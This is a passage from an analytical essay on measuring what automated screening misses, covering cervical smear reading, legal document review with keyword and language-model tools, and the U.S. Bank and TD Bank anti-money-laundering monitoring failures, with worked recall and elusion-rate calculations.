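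The trial also does not measure the total number of lesions, because most women with two negative readings never had a colposcopy. If the two methods missed lesions independently, the table would imply that both missed about 4.5 (83 × 31 / 577), but doctors found 16 that both had missed. In 13 of those cases, both readings were negative and the woman had a colposcopy because a doctor suspected disease or because she was already under follow-up. Of the 43,291 women whose smears were negative on both readings, only 106 had a known colposcopy result, and about one in eight of those had a lesion. These women were at higher risk than the rest, so that rate does not apply to everyone, but the true number of lesions missed by both methods is likely to be well above 16. One probable reason both methods miss the same lesions is that some samples contain no abnormal cells.

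### Why other studies favoured the machines

Most of the earlier studies that Kitchener and colleagues summarise found more abnormal smears with machine assistance. In 55,164 pairs of samples, Davey and colleagues found 1.29 more cases of confirmed high-grade disease per 1,000 women with the ThinPrep imager than with manual reading of conventional smears, in which a clinician spreads the cells directly on the glass. The imager used liquid-based slides, for which the laboratory suspends the sample in fluid and makes a cleaner preparation. The study therefore tested a new slide preparation and a new reading method together.

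Other studies compared different groups of women. Lozano reported that high-grade smears were 38% more common among 39,717 slides read with the ThinPrep imager than among 87,262 liquid-based slides read by hand. Tissue samples confirmed nearly the same share in each group, 83% and 84%, so false alarms don't explain the increase. Differences between the two groups of women might, and a study of this kind can't rule that out.

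The reference standard also matters. Wilbur and colleagues had 12,313 slides read both ways and reported a sensitivity for high-grade smears of 85.3% with FocalPoint and 65.7% by hand, though specificity was 2.6 points lower with FocalPoint. They judged the readings against an expert verdict on the slides, not against tissue. Roberts and colleagues had ThinPrep slides read both ways and used tissue results. As in the Manchester trial, manual reading was more sensitive (86.8% against 81.1%).

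Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, reported 20% more high-grade smears with the imager than by hand in a set of 1,500 slides. At the Manchester rate of 1.2%, a set that size would contain about 18 high-grade smears, so a 20% increase would be three or four slides.

A Scottish study of the ThinPrep imager, which found sensitivity similar to manual reading, is the strongest reason not to treat the Manchester result as final. It involved six laboratories, while the Manchester trial used one laboratory and a small group of trained readers. Readers were responsible for most of the Manchester losses, so readers elsewhere might have missed fewer lesions. A review summarised by INAHTA, an international network of health technology assessment agencies, also found inconsistent results across studies. Even in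 Manchester, ThinPrep alone came close to manual reading for CIN3+, with a relative sensitivity of 0.97 on routine smears (0.91 to 1.03).

### Slides that nobody reads

FocalPoint's "no further review" category did better than its selected fields. In Kitchener and colleagues' study, FocalPoint ranked 20,882 slides and marked 4,569 of them (22%) for no further review. Ten of the 321 women with CIN2+ (3.1%) had slides in this category, an elusion rate of about one in 460. Among routine smears alone, the category included two of 222 women with CIN2+. The fifth of the remaining slides ranked most suspicious included 205 of the 321 women with CIN2+.

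The researchers could count the 10 only because people had also read those slides by hand and a few women had colposcopies for other reasons. Lesions that neither method found are missing from the count. Rapid review also passed all four slides from women with CIN3+, the worst cases.

According to LabMedica's trade-press article *automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*, the English screening programme later approved "no further review", in which no one reads the slides the machine clears. It based this on the same trial that led researchers to reject machine-selected fields. The decision makes sense because the machine was better at identifying slides with nothing to find than at helping people recognise the cells on the others. Releasing a fifth of slides unread would have lost up to 3% of known lesions, whereas reading only the selected fields lost 8%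 relative to manual reading.

### Two checks on slides called negative

US federal rules require a qualified supervisor or senior reader to re-read at least 10% of the smears that a laboratory's staff call negative. The 10% must include both randomly chosen slides and slides from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), proposed guidance with the same percentage and mix. English laboratories instead gave nearly every negative slide a rapid review.

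In the Manchester trial, rapid review after machine-assisted reading recovered 21 high-grade and 211 low-grade smears that the first reader had called negative. After manual reading, it recovered 15 high-grade and 161 low-grade smears. About three-quarters of high-grade smears with a known colposcopy result turned out to be CIN2+, so the 21 represent about 16 CIN2+ lesions. Without those lesions, the relative sensitivity of machine-assisted reading would have been about 0.90 instead of 0.92.

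Another 47 high-grade smears that manual reading detected were still negative at the end of the machine-assisted process. Rapid review therefore found about 21 out of 68, or 31%, of the high-grade smears that machine-assisted reading had missed. This estimate is rough because senior checkers may have dismissed some of the 47 after the first reader flagged them, and because nobody knows how many smears every reader missed. The equivalent figure for manual reading is 15 out of 27, or 56%.

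The trial didn't test the American rule, but the same figures allow a comparison. A random tenth of the negative slides would contain about seven of the 68 missed smears, so even a perfect re-reading would find only about a third as many as rapid review did. In the recall formula, a careful look at a tenth of the slides has s = 0.1 and h2 of at most 1. A quick look at all of them has s = 1, so it finds more as long as its h2 is above 0.1, and here h2 was about 0.3.

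Rapid review after machine-assisted reading took about 235 hours for every 10,000 negative slides, and carefully re-reading 1,000 of them would take about 90. Rapid review finds three times as many missed smears for 2.6 times the work, so it is slightly more efficient per hour even if the careful reader never errs. It does better because it covers every slide and because a person can notice many abnormal smears in a minute and a half. A slide that the first reader missed through inattention may look obviously abnormal to someone else. Slides with only a few abnormal cells are harder to catch in either check, and the rare-target effect makes both readers more likely to miss them.

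The 10% rule can do better than a random tenth because it includes slides from higher-risk women. If those women have more than their share of missed lesions, s rises above 0.1 for the same number of readings. To match rapid review's 31%, the targeted tenth would have to contain at least 31% of the missed smears. A ranking like FocalPoint's could help choose those slides, but the same machine also selects the fields, so it may give a low rank to slides whose abnormal cells it failed to select.

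The random part of the sample also gives a rough estimate of how much the laboratory misses. In the Manchester trial, manual reading missed 47 known lesions among more than 43,000 negative slides. A random tenth of the slides would contain about five of those lesions, enough to reveal a very poor error rate but too few to distinguish a good laboratory from an average one. The careful reading still gives a better estimate than rapid review, which misses so many abnormal smears that its count of errors is far too low.

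### Digital systems and their galleries

In 2024 the FDA authorised an AI system from Hologic that selects images from a photograph of the whole slide for the reader to examine on a screen. The regulatory definition reproduced in RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035* describes the software as "selecting and presenting areas of interest". These images have the same role as the 22 fields, so a reader who sees nothing abnormal in them may never look at the rest of the slide.

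Results from similar systems in China are encouraging. *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, reports that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading, with an inconsequential decrease in specificity. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the smears that the AI had classified as normal. That figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because nearly 8% of usable smears in Manchester were abnormal, so a machine that passed slides at random would have been correct on about 92% of them. A 99% confirmation rate among several hundred thousand normal results would still leave thousands of abnormal smears.

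*Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* reports a randomised comparison of AI alone, specialists alone and specialists assisted by AI. The assisted specialists were the most accurate. They had higher specificity than AI alone but about the same sensitivity, as one would expect if they mainly removed false alarms.

Neither result shows what a gallery leaves out, and no published study appears to have measured it directly. The Manchester method could be used to measure it. People who hadn't seen the gallery would read the whole slide, doctors would confirm the lesions from tissue, and a panel would check whether the gallery contained the abnormal cells. Digital slides make part of this easier because the laboratory can keep the complete image. When a woman with a negative report is later found to have a lesion, an expert can open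 the stored slide and see whether it contained abnormal cells and whether the software showed them to the reader.

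## Legal document search: estimating what was left behind by sampling it

A law firm keeps the documents its software passed over, so it can sample them later. Blair and Maron (1985) did this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, for a company defending a large lawsuit. The defence team had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved every document containing the words a user specified. The lawyers read only what the searches retrieved, so they were reviewing only machine-flagged items, with keyword search doing the flagging.

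The two lawyers who led the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into a search and sent the lawyer copies of the documents it found. The lawyer rated every one and could ask for more searching. Both lawyers required the searches to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level.

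Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents. Recall was 20% or lower for four requests in five.

To estimate the misses, the researchers sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to a typical request, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. They instead drew random samples from groups of unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones. The lawyers rated the samples without knowing that their own searches had missed these documents. Because the researchers did not count misses outside the chosen groups, the 20% estimate of average recall is an upper limit. They thought they might have found fewer than half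 of the missing documents, in which case average recall was about 11% or less.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. One request sought everything about an accident at issue in the lawsuit, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and relevant names. Some of the people involved had instead written of a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". Documents about a device called "trap correction" also referred to it as "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours looking for other names for the device and stopped only because they ran out of time.

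Many single words retrieved over 10,000 documents, so users narrowed their searches by requiring several words to appear together. Each added word also excluded relevant documents. If a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document, a five-word search finds less than 3% of the relevant documents. Requiring more words has the same effect as raising a machine's threshold.

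The study took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars, or nearly $10,000 a request. In *STAIRS redux*, Blair (1996) later reviewed the method and explained how it reduces five main kinds of uncertainty in recall estimates.

### Why reading the retrieved documents could not reveal the gap

The lawyers were good judges of the documents they saw. When Blair and Maron gave them some documents more than once without telling them, their ratings were almost identical. Having a lawyer run the searches did not clearly improve recall. On five requests, the lawyer's searches averaged 15% recall and the paralegals' 11%, a difference that chance could explain.

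Suppose a search retrieves 100 documents and the lawyer finds 79 of them relevant. If another 26 relevant documents remain in the collection, recall is 75%. If another 316 remain, recall is 20%. The lawyer reads the same 100 documents either way, so rereading them more carefully can't show which case is true.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this in general. They compare a collection with a second one that is identical except that every unflagged item is relevant. Anyone who examines only flagged items sees the same thing in both, even if they know the machine's output for every item, and so must report the same upper limit on the number of misses. To be valid in the second collection, that limit must be at least the number of unflagged items.

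The proof covers methods that must work for any pattern of machine errors. An operator who assumes the machine's scores are calibrated can estimate the misses from those scores, as Muric and Minton do. But checking that assumption for low-scoring items requires people to read some of them.

### The elusion test and the 3/n rule

Lawyers now often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant. In continuous active learning, a common version, the software updates its ranking as reviewers work and gives them the highest-ranked documents next. The reviewers stop when they are finding few relevant documents, and nobody reads the rest.

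Lawyers can check the result by reading a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that is relevant estimates the elusion rate, and multiplying it by the number of discarded documents estimates how many relevant ones the review missed. If 10 of 2,000 sampled documents are relevant and the software discarded 400,000, the estimate is 2,000 missed documents.

A sample that contains no relevant documents does not show that there are none. If a share q of the discarded documents is relevant, the probability that n random picks include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that probability falls to 5%:

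q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

In the million-item example, the machine flagged 80 threats and left 999,000 items unflagged. The table shows what we could conclude about the unflagged items if samples of different sizes contained no threats.

| Unflagged items reviewed, none a threat | Upper bound on elusion rate | Misses still possible | Lowest machine recall still possible |
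|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.2% | about 2,000 | 4% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | about 200 | 29% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | about 20 | 80% |

Reviewers would have to check about 150,000 unflagged items and find no misses to show that there are 20 misses or fewer, compared with 1,000 reviews of flagged items. A more exact figure is about 133,000, because each item leaves the pool once it is reviewed.

If the machine has missed 20 threats, a sample of 150,000 would contain three of them on average and would have only a 4% chance of containing none. If reviewers find three, the best estimate is 20 misses, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 55. After 150,000 reviews, the operator would know only that the machine's recall is probably between 59% and 94%.

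A more sophisticated sampling plan can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit able to rule out m misses in a pool of N₀ unflagged items must examine a number of them proportional to N₀/m. This holds even if the auditors choose each item based on earlier results and also read every flagged item. A simple random sample already achieves that scaling. To do much better, the operator has to know something about where the misses are, which is the idea behind sampling near the threshold.

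### When relevant documents are common

Relevant documents usually make up a much larger share of a legal collection than threats do of baggage. Suppose the software flagged 39,000 relevant documents and discarded 400,000 others. If a sample of 2,000 discarded documents contains no relevant ones, the software missed at most about 600, so its recall is at least 98%. In the million-item example, where the machine found only 80 threats, a clean sample of the same size would leave about 1,500 possible misses.

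*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analyses 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and marked 73 as relevant. That sample was enough to place one method's recall between 52% and 75% and another's between 78% and 94%. Finding 73 threats by random sampling in the million-item system would take about 730,000 reviews. Even the rarest topic in a 2009 legal search test cited in the paper made up 0.3% of 569,034 emails, or about 1,700 relevant documents.

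A modest sample can also estimate misses outside legal search. *TensorBound* sampled 600 of the 6,729 records that its filter had excluded and found four faults, which implies about 45 misses among all the excluded records. People confirmed 264 faults among the records that the filter kept, so its estimated recall is about 85%.

The researchers drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one faults respectively. The recall estimates from the separate batches would have been 100%, 72% and 89%. An auditor who stopped after the first batch, which had no faults, could have ruled out only recall below about 72%.

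### A validation protocol ordered by a court

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over responsive documents, meaning those that match its requests. The side that holds the documents also runs the search, and it has little reason to look for documents it missed. *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In Re Broiler Chicken*, from ACEDS, an association for electronic discovery specialists, describes court support for parties who choose technology-assisted review (TAR) as well established. Many judges and parties were much less sure how to check that a review had found everything.

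Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a way to check. Jeffrey Gilbert was the magistrate judge in the case, and he issued the order with Maura Grossman, the special master overseeing the search and a regular co-author of Cormack's. When the producing side believes its review is substantially complete, it must draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review identified as responsive
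- 500 documents that a human reviewer rejected
- 2,000 documents that the software excluded from human review

The producing side then mixes all 3,000 documents together. A lawyer who knows the case decides whether each one is responsive, without knowing which group it came from or how anyone had coded it. This keeps the lawyer from expecting the excluded documents to be irrelevant. The lawyer may have worked on the original review, so the test is blind but not independent of the producing side.

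The order gives a formula for recall. Suppose the review identified 40,000 documents as responsive, reviewers rejected 60,000, and the software excluded 400,000. The expert checks a sample from each group. In a sample of 500 documents identified as responsive, the expert confirms 450, which implies 36,000 responsive documents found. In a sample of 500 rejected documents, 25 are responsive, which implies that reviewers wrongly rejected 3,000. In a sample of 2,000 excluded documents, 10 are responsive, which implies 2,000 machine misses. Estimated recall is 36,000 / (36,000 + 3,000 + 2,000), or 88%.

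This protocol estimates both parts of the recall formula from 3,000 readings. The software passed 39,000 of the 41,000 responsive documents to reviewers, so r is 95%. The reviewers recognised 36,000 of those 39,000, so h1 is 92%. Airport certification measures only r, and planted images among alarmed bags measure only h1.

The protocol assumes that the collection is already adequate, but the producing side may have used keywords to reduce it before running the ranking software. If that keyword search failed as the searches in STAIRS did, it would leave relevant documents out of all three samples. The order deals with this separately by letting the other side propose better search terms and ask for some people's email to skip the keyword stage.

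### Why a low elusion rate is not enough

Whether an elusion rate of 0.5% is reassuring depends on how many relevant documents the software found. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the software discarded 400,000 documents, 2,000 of which were relevant.

| Relevant documents flagged | Relevant documents missed | Elusion rate | Software's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 95% |
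| 6,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 75% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 20% |

In *TensorBound*, the researchers decided before sampling that the filter would pass if they could show that at least 95% of its exclusions were correct. Up to 21 faults in the 600 sampled records would have met that test, but 21 faults would have implied about 236 misses and a recall of only 53%.

The elusion rate is still useful because it indicates how much work it would take to find more relevant documents. At 0.5%, reviewers would have to read about 200 discarded documents for each additional relevant one, and US courts weigh the cost of further searching against its likely value. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also note that lawyers may care more about how much relevant material remains than about recall. A low elusion rate can therefore support a decision to stop, but it can't show that the search found most of the relevant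 documents.

Under Gilbert's order, recall alone doesn't decide whether a review is adequate either. An estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure may be acceptable and a higher one may not be enough. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review found. The samples give some evidence about this, but they are unlikely to include a crucial document if there is only one. If it is among 400,000 discarded documents, a sample of 2,000 has a 0.5% chance of including it.

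The sides also disagree about who gets to see the sample. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), both electronic discovery lawyers, link the attention the order received to the controversy over disclosing validation sets, which include irrelevant documents and the producing side's coding decisions. Under the order, the other side gets the expert's decision on all 3,000 documents and a copy of any responsive document the review missed, unless it is legally privileged. It does not get the unproduced documents that the expert called irrelevant, so it can't check those decisions.

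If the samples suggest that many important documents remain, the review continues and the producing side may have to repeat the validation. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that repeating it would require a new sample, because once lawyers have used the misses in one sample to improve the search, they can no longer use that sample to estimate how much the improved search still misses. An operator who fixes a problem therefore has to pay for another audit to confirm the fix.

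### Language models as reviewers

Lawyers at the firm Redgrave used the opioid documents to compare two products from the legal software company Relativity. They reported that a language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents and an older ranking tool found 64%. Cormack and Grossman dispute the comparison because the firm counted everything the language model marked as relevant, but counted the ranking tool's documents only if contract lawyers also judged them relevant. In the recall formula, the language model's figure corresponds to r and the ranking tool's to r·h1.

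| | Recall without human review | Recall after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88% | 59.5% |
| Ranking tool | 97% | 64% |

The ranking tool did slightly better on either basis, but the sample had only 73 relevant documents, so the difference could be due to chance. The tool also had to flag 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reach 97%. Cormack and Grossman conclude that neither product was better than the other. They also report that their own method, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, performed about as well as the language model. That comparison is less independent because the method is theirs, but they used published software that others can test.

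In both rows, human review removed about a third of the documents the expert considered relevant. The contract lawyers may not have been careless, because the disagreement went both ways. They rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents at least one of them marked as relevant. One expert who judged the same documents at different times agreed with himself on 60% to 81%.

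Disagreement on this scale is a bigger problem for sampling when relevant items are rare. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one irrelevant document in 1,000 as relevant. This would make little difference in the opioid collection, where 7.3% of documents are relevant. But among the unflagged items in the million-item example, only one in 50,000 is a real threat, so the reviewer would make about 50 mistaken finds for every real one. Any apparent miss would need a second, more careful check.

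Language models also vary widely in how much they miss. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reports tests in which language models selected studies for systematic reviews, which aim to gather all the research on a question. The models missed more than half of the relevant papers in 46 of 54 tests, and the share missed ranged from 14% to 100%. An 88% result in one lawsuit therefore does little to predict recall in the next, so each new use needs its own sample of rejected documents.

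A second model can look for the first one's misses. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes 1,131 records, 209 of which none of four screening workflows had selected. A later run with GPT-5.4 selected 13 of the 209. The researchers read the titles and abstracts of those 13 and judged 11 clearly irrelevant and two worth retrieving in full. This found two possible misses with little effort, but the researchers had again reviewed only flagged records, so they learned nothing about the other 196, which nobody had checked in full.

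### Whether to audit flagged or unflagged records

An auditor who can read only a fixed number of items has to divide them between flagged and unflagged ones. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studies this choice using 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements that a small language model had labelled as remote or not. About 95% of the jobs it labelled as remote were remote according to their text, so the model did very well on the usual check, which is to read some of the flagged items. But it had missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote.

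The elusion rate was a poor guide to those misses. Farahat divided the jobs into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag them. In the group where remote jobs were rarest, only 1.2% of the unflagged jobs were remote, but the model had missed 73% of the remote jobs (44 of 60). In the group where they were most common, 26% of the unflagged jobs were remote, and the model had missed 53% of the remote jobs. An auditor comparing elusion rates would have concluded that the model performed best in the first group, even though it missed a larger share of the remote jobs there than in the second.

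The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than the ones the model found in the same group, partly because the model tended to overlook brief mentions of remote work in long advertisements, which were usually for better-paid jobs. Farahat calculates that the model's misses caused a study of remote pay to underestimate the pay gap by nearly 40%, and that correcting only the false alarms would not have fixed the error. This is one dataset, and he shows that false alarms can matter more when misses are random and the flagged items include many errors.

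He therefore recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records drawn from both flagged and unflagged items, then a larger sample from whichever group contributes more error. In the LinkedIn data, 350 readings were enough to show that the second round should focus on the unflagged jobs. The readers should not see the outcome under study. In an early round, a reader who could see the salaries made decisions about which jobs were remote that followed pay about three times as closely as in blind reading, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

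Reading the misses also suggested a way to reduce them. About half of the missed advertisements did not mention where the employee would work, so a person reading the same text would have missed them too. Most of these gave their location as "United States", and employers had marked nearly 99% of the jobs with that location as remote. Adding a rule that labelled every job with that location as remote raised the model's recall from 45% to 72%, and the share of false alarms among its flags fell slightly.

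## Bank transaction monitoring: sampling just below the alert threshold

Legal reviewers need to sample many of the documents their software discards because nobody knows where the misses are. Banks can use smaller samples. Their software compares customers' activity with a threshold, and activity just below it probably resembles the activity that set off alerts, so even a small sample from there can contain many misses. U.S. Bank took such samples for about five years, then stopped because of what they showed. TD Bank applied no threshold to most transactions, so this kind of sampling could not have reached them.

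### From transaction to report

US law requires banks to report suspicious activity worth $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Activity is suspicious if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading reporting rules, or that a transaction has no lawful purpose.

Large banks rely on software to find money laundering. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on TD Bank, which the bank admitted in its October 2024 guilty plea, the software checks transactions against rules, each describing a pattern that can indicate laundering. One of TD's rules flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 within five days. When a customer's transactions fit a pattern, the software raises an alert. An analyst then closes the alert or passes it on for investigation, and some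 investigations end in a suspicious activity report to FinCEN.

Banks mostly review only the transactions that software flags, though branch staff can also refer customers who worry them. Nobody knows how much laundering passes through a bank, so banks judge an alert by whether it led to a suspicious activity report. A report records only a suspicion, and some of the customers reported are innocent.

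### What the test measures

In below-threshold testing, investigators review a sample of activity that fell just short of an alert as if it had set one off. The share of reviews that lead to a report estimates the precision of the extra alerts a slightly lower threshold would produce. The bank might reasonably leave the threshold alone if one review in 100 leads to a report, but the threshold is much too high if one in two does.

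Unlike an elusion test, this can't give an estimate of recall, because the sample contains nothing from far below the threshold.

### U.S. Bank: alerts to fit the staff

U.S. Bank was the fifth-largest bank in the United States when its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, settled criminal charges in February 2018. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate, describes a monitoring program called SearchSpace that the bank began using in 2004. One part scored each transaction every month for how unusual it was for the customer, and the other was a set of 22 rules.

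On the vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every transaction above a certain score. Managers cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. They also capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. In project memos, the bank justified the cuts as a way to concentrate on the rules, which found suspicious activity more often than the scores did. But in internal notes from as early as 2005, staff described the limits as increasingly based on staffing. For much of the period, the bank had 25 to 30 investigators.

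A fixed quota acts like a threshold that rises as the bank grows. If unusual activity doubles and the quota stays at 500, half of the activity that would once have set off an alert no longer does. This lowers r in the recall formula.

The bank also failed to review many of the alerts it did produce, which lowers h1. In June 2013 its wire-transfer rules flagged over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a further restriction that kept the rules from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after the first, even if the first had led to a report. An internal review of three rules in 2013 concluded that the restriction had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

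### What the tests found, and how they ended

The bank was running below-threshold tests by 2007. Each month, staff reviewed a few items that were less than 10% below the threshold. By October 2009 they had reviewed 47, and 17 had led to reports. The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program gave the rate as 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer, but 17 of 47 is 36%. He warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" for reviewing more alerts, and asked to discuss hiring. After he repeated the request the following April, the bank hired two more investigators.

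In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that, over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled items had led to reports, depending on the rule; FinCEN gives the average as 50%. In the million-item example, only 8% of the items the machine flagged were threats, so the sampled items, which U.S. Bank's software had not flagged, led to reports far more often than that machine's flagged items turned out to be threats.

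The staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had no one to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers found this way would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind that claim used a small sample in which fewer than half had done so, and it did not account for the delay before those customers were reviewed.

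A new officer, who took over the program that July, ordered an end to the quota on scored alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with a fixed score threshold, set to still produce about 500 alerts a month. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, received papers in 2008 and 2010 that included the monthly targets and the test results. Bank officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts. In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits.

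A consultant then sampled 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits. For 26 of them (38%), it found no reasonable explanation for the activity. The bank later searched stored records that it had not flagged at the time. This look-back review covered only six-month periods and included 1.7 billion deposit-account transactions and some smaller sets of records. It produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on $719 million of transactions, and 1,528 of those reports came from alerts that the bank had suppressed. The true number of missed reports must be higher, since the caps lasted for years.

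About 9% of the look-back alerts led to reports, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the look-back also covered other failures, but one would expect a lower yield further from the threshold. Applying the 50% rate to everything below the threshold would have greatly overestimated the misses.

The look-back also shows why the bank could not have relied on random sampling. It produced about one report for every 800,000 transactions. A report can cover many transactions, so this overstates how rare suspicious transactions were, but a random sample of a few thousand would probably still have found very few.

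### TD Bank: transactions that no rule covered

Between January 2018 and April 2024, the monitoring software at TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, failed to screen 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These were more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. They included domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments between banks, as well as most checks and transfers between TD accounts. Many of these payments carried little risk, but the bank never systematically reviewed its decision to leave them out, and in 2012 an executive rejected a proposal for rules on domestic ACH payments.

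FinCEN found that TD failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Three laundering networks moved at least $671 million in suspected criminal proceeds through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who deposited cash at TD branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and used it to buy official bank checks and send wires. The bank switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses in 2011, intending to recalibrate them, and didn't restore them until late 2022.

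Even where TD had a rule, it could be useless. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules designed for wire transfers. Those rules raised alerts only when a personal account received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so Zelle activity could rarely trigger an alert.

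### Why a sample near the threshold would have missed this

TD's executives knew about the U.S. Bank case. After that settlement, the officer responsible for TD's compliance with the reporting law told a committee that TD tested below the threshold of each of its rules. In fact, from 2018 through 2022, TD tested the thresholds of only one of its approximately 40 rules.

Testing all 40 would have been worthwhile, but it would not have exposed the main gap. A below-threshold sample contains only activity that some rule measures and that was slightly too small or too ordinary to trigger an alert. If no rule measures checks, the sample will never contain one.

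Suppose 1,000 customers are laundering money through a bank, 600 of them with types of payment that no rule covers. The rules flag 300 of the other 400. Another 60 fall just below a threshold and 40 fall far below it. A complete review of the activity just below the thresholds would find those 60. The bank would then know of 360 launderers, and it might conclude that its software had caught 83% of all the launderers among its customers. The true figure is 30%, and lowering the thresholds to catch the 60 would raise it only to 36%.

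Testing the rules that covered Zelle would not have helped much either. The sample would have come from accounts that moved roughly $8,000 to $10,000 in five days, and it would have been mostly wires. Suspicious Zelle activity usually involves more payments of smaller amounts.

Staff could have found the gap much more simply by picking 100 transactions at random and checking which rules had screened each one. They would have seen that about 92 had not been screened by any rule, without having to judge whether any of the 100 was suspicious.

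According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD never made a comparison of this kind to verify what its software covered. TD admitted only the facts in its plea, so the order's other findings are FinCEN's own. A 2017 assessment correctly recorded that TD did not monitor domestic ACH payments, but later ones listed ACH as covered because the software monitored a small number of international payments. In 2023, while TD was preparing to replace the software, an outside consultant warned it to expect many more alerts. One comparison showed that the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. Executives saw at least four presentations on the gap, but TD began to address it only after a regulator learned of it.

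### What branch staff noticed

Branch employees saw some of what the software missed. Sze's deposits were conspicuous, and TD employees referred members of his network to the investigations unit several times. In May 2020, one referral identified two people working together to deposit cash at several branches. The report TD filed did not explain this clearly or name both people as subjects. A manager then told branch staff they did not need to send more referrals about these people for six months because an investigation was already under way. Some employees concluded that the unit had approved the activity.

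U.S. Bank's software did not monitor Western Union transfers by people who had no account at the bank. Employees who saw suspicious transfers filled in referral forms, but no one investigated the forms about money laundering until June 2013. The consultant estimated from a sample that, as a result, the bank failed to file about 77 reports between June 2009 and December 2011.

People at both banks found threats independently of the machine, and the loss came afterwards, when investigators ignored or mishandled those findings. In the recall formula, h2 has to include those later steps, as h1 does for flagged items.

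### Learning only from alerts

Banks use investigators' verdicts to adjust their software. If most of a rule's alerts turn out to be harmless, staff raise its threshold or delete the rule. FinCEN found that TD's early adjustments focused on the share of alerts that led to reports and on reducing false alarms. An outside review in 2017 recommended that the bank also pay attention to finding real cases. When managers later considered changes to the rules for high-risk countries, they approved only those that would not increase the number of false alarms. TD added no new rules from 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine during the period its plea covers.

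Tuning of this kind can make a system look better while it gets worse. Suppose one rule produces 1,000 alerts and 200 reports, and another produces 1,000 alerts and 50 reports. Deleting the second rule halves the workload and raises the share of alerts that lead to reports from 12.5% to 20%, but it also loses a fifth of the reports. Investigators then see no alerts from the deleted rule, so their verdicts can't show whether the kind of laundering it caught has grown.

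A machine-learning model has the same problem if its training data consist only of verdicts on alerts. It learns to separate suspicious from harmless activity among the cases that the old software flagged. Its scores for other activity are guesses, and those that are too low are never corrected because investigators don't see low-scoring activity. Retraining more often doesn't help, since each new batch of verdicts covers only activity the model already scores highly.

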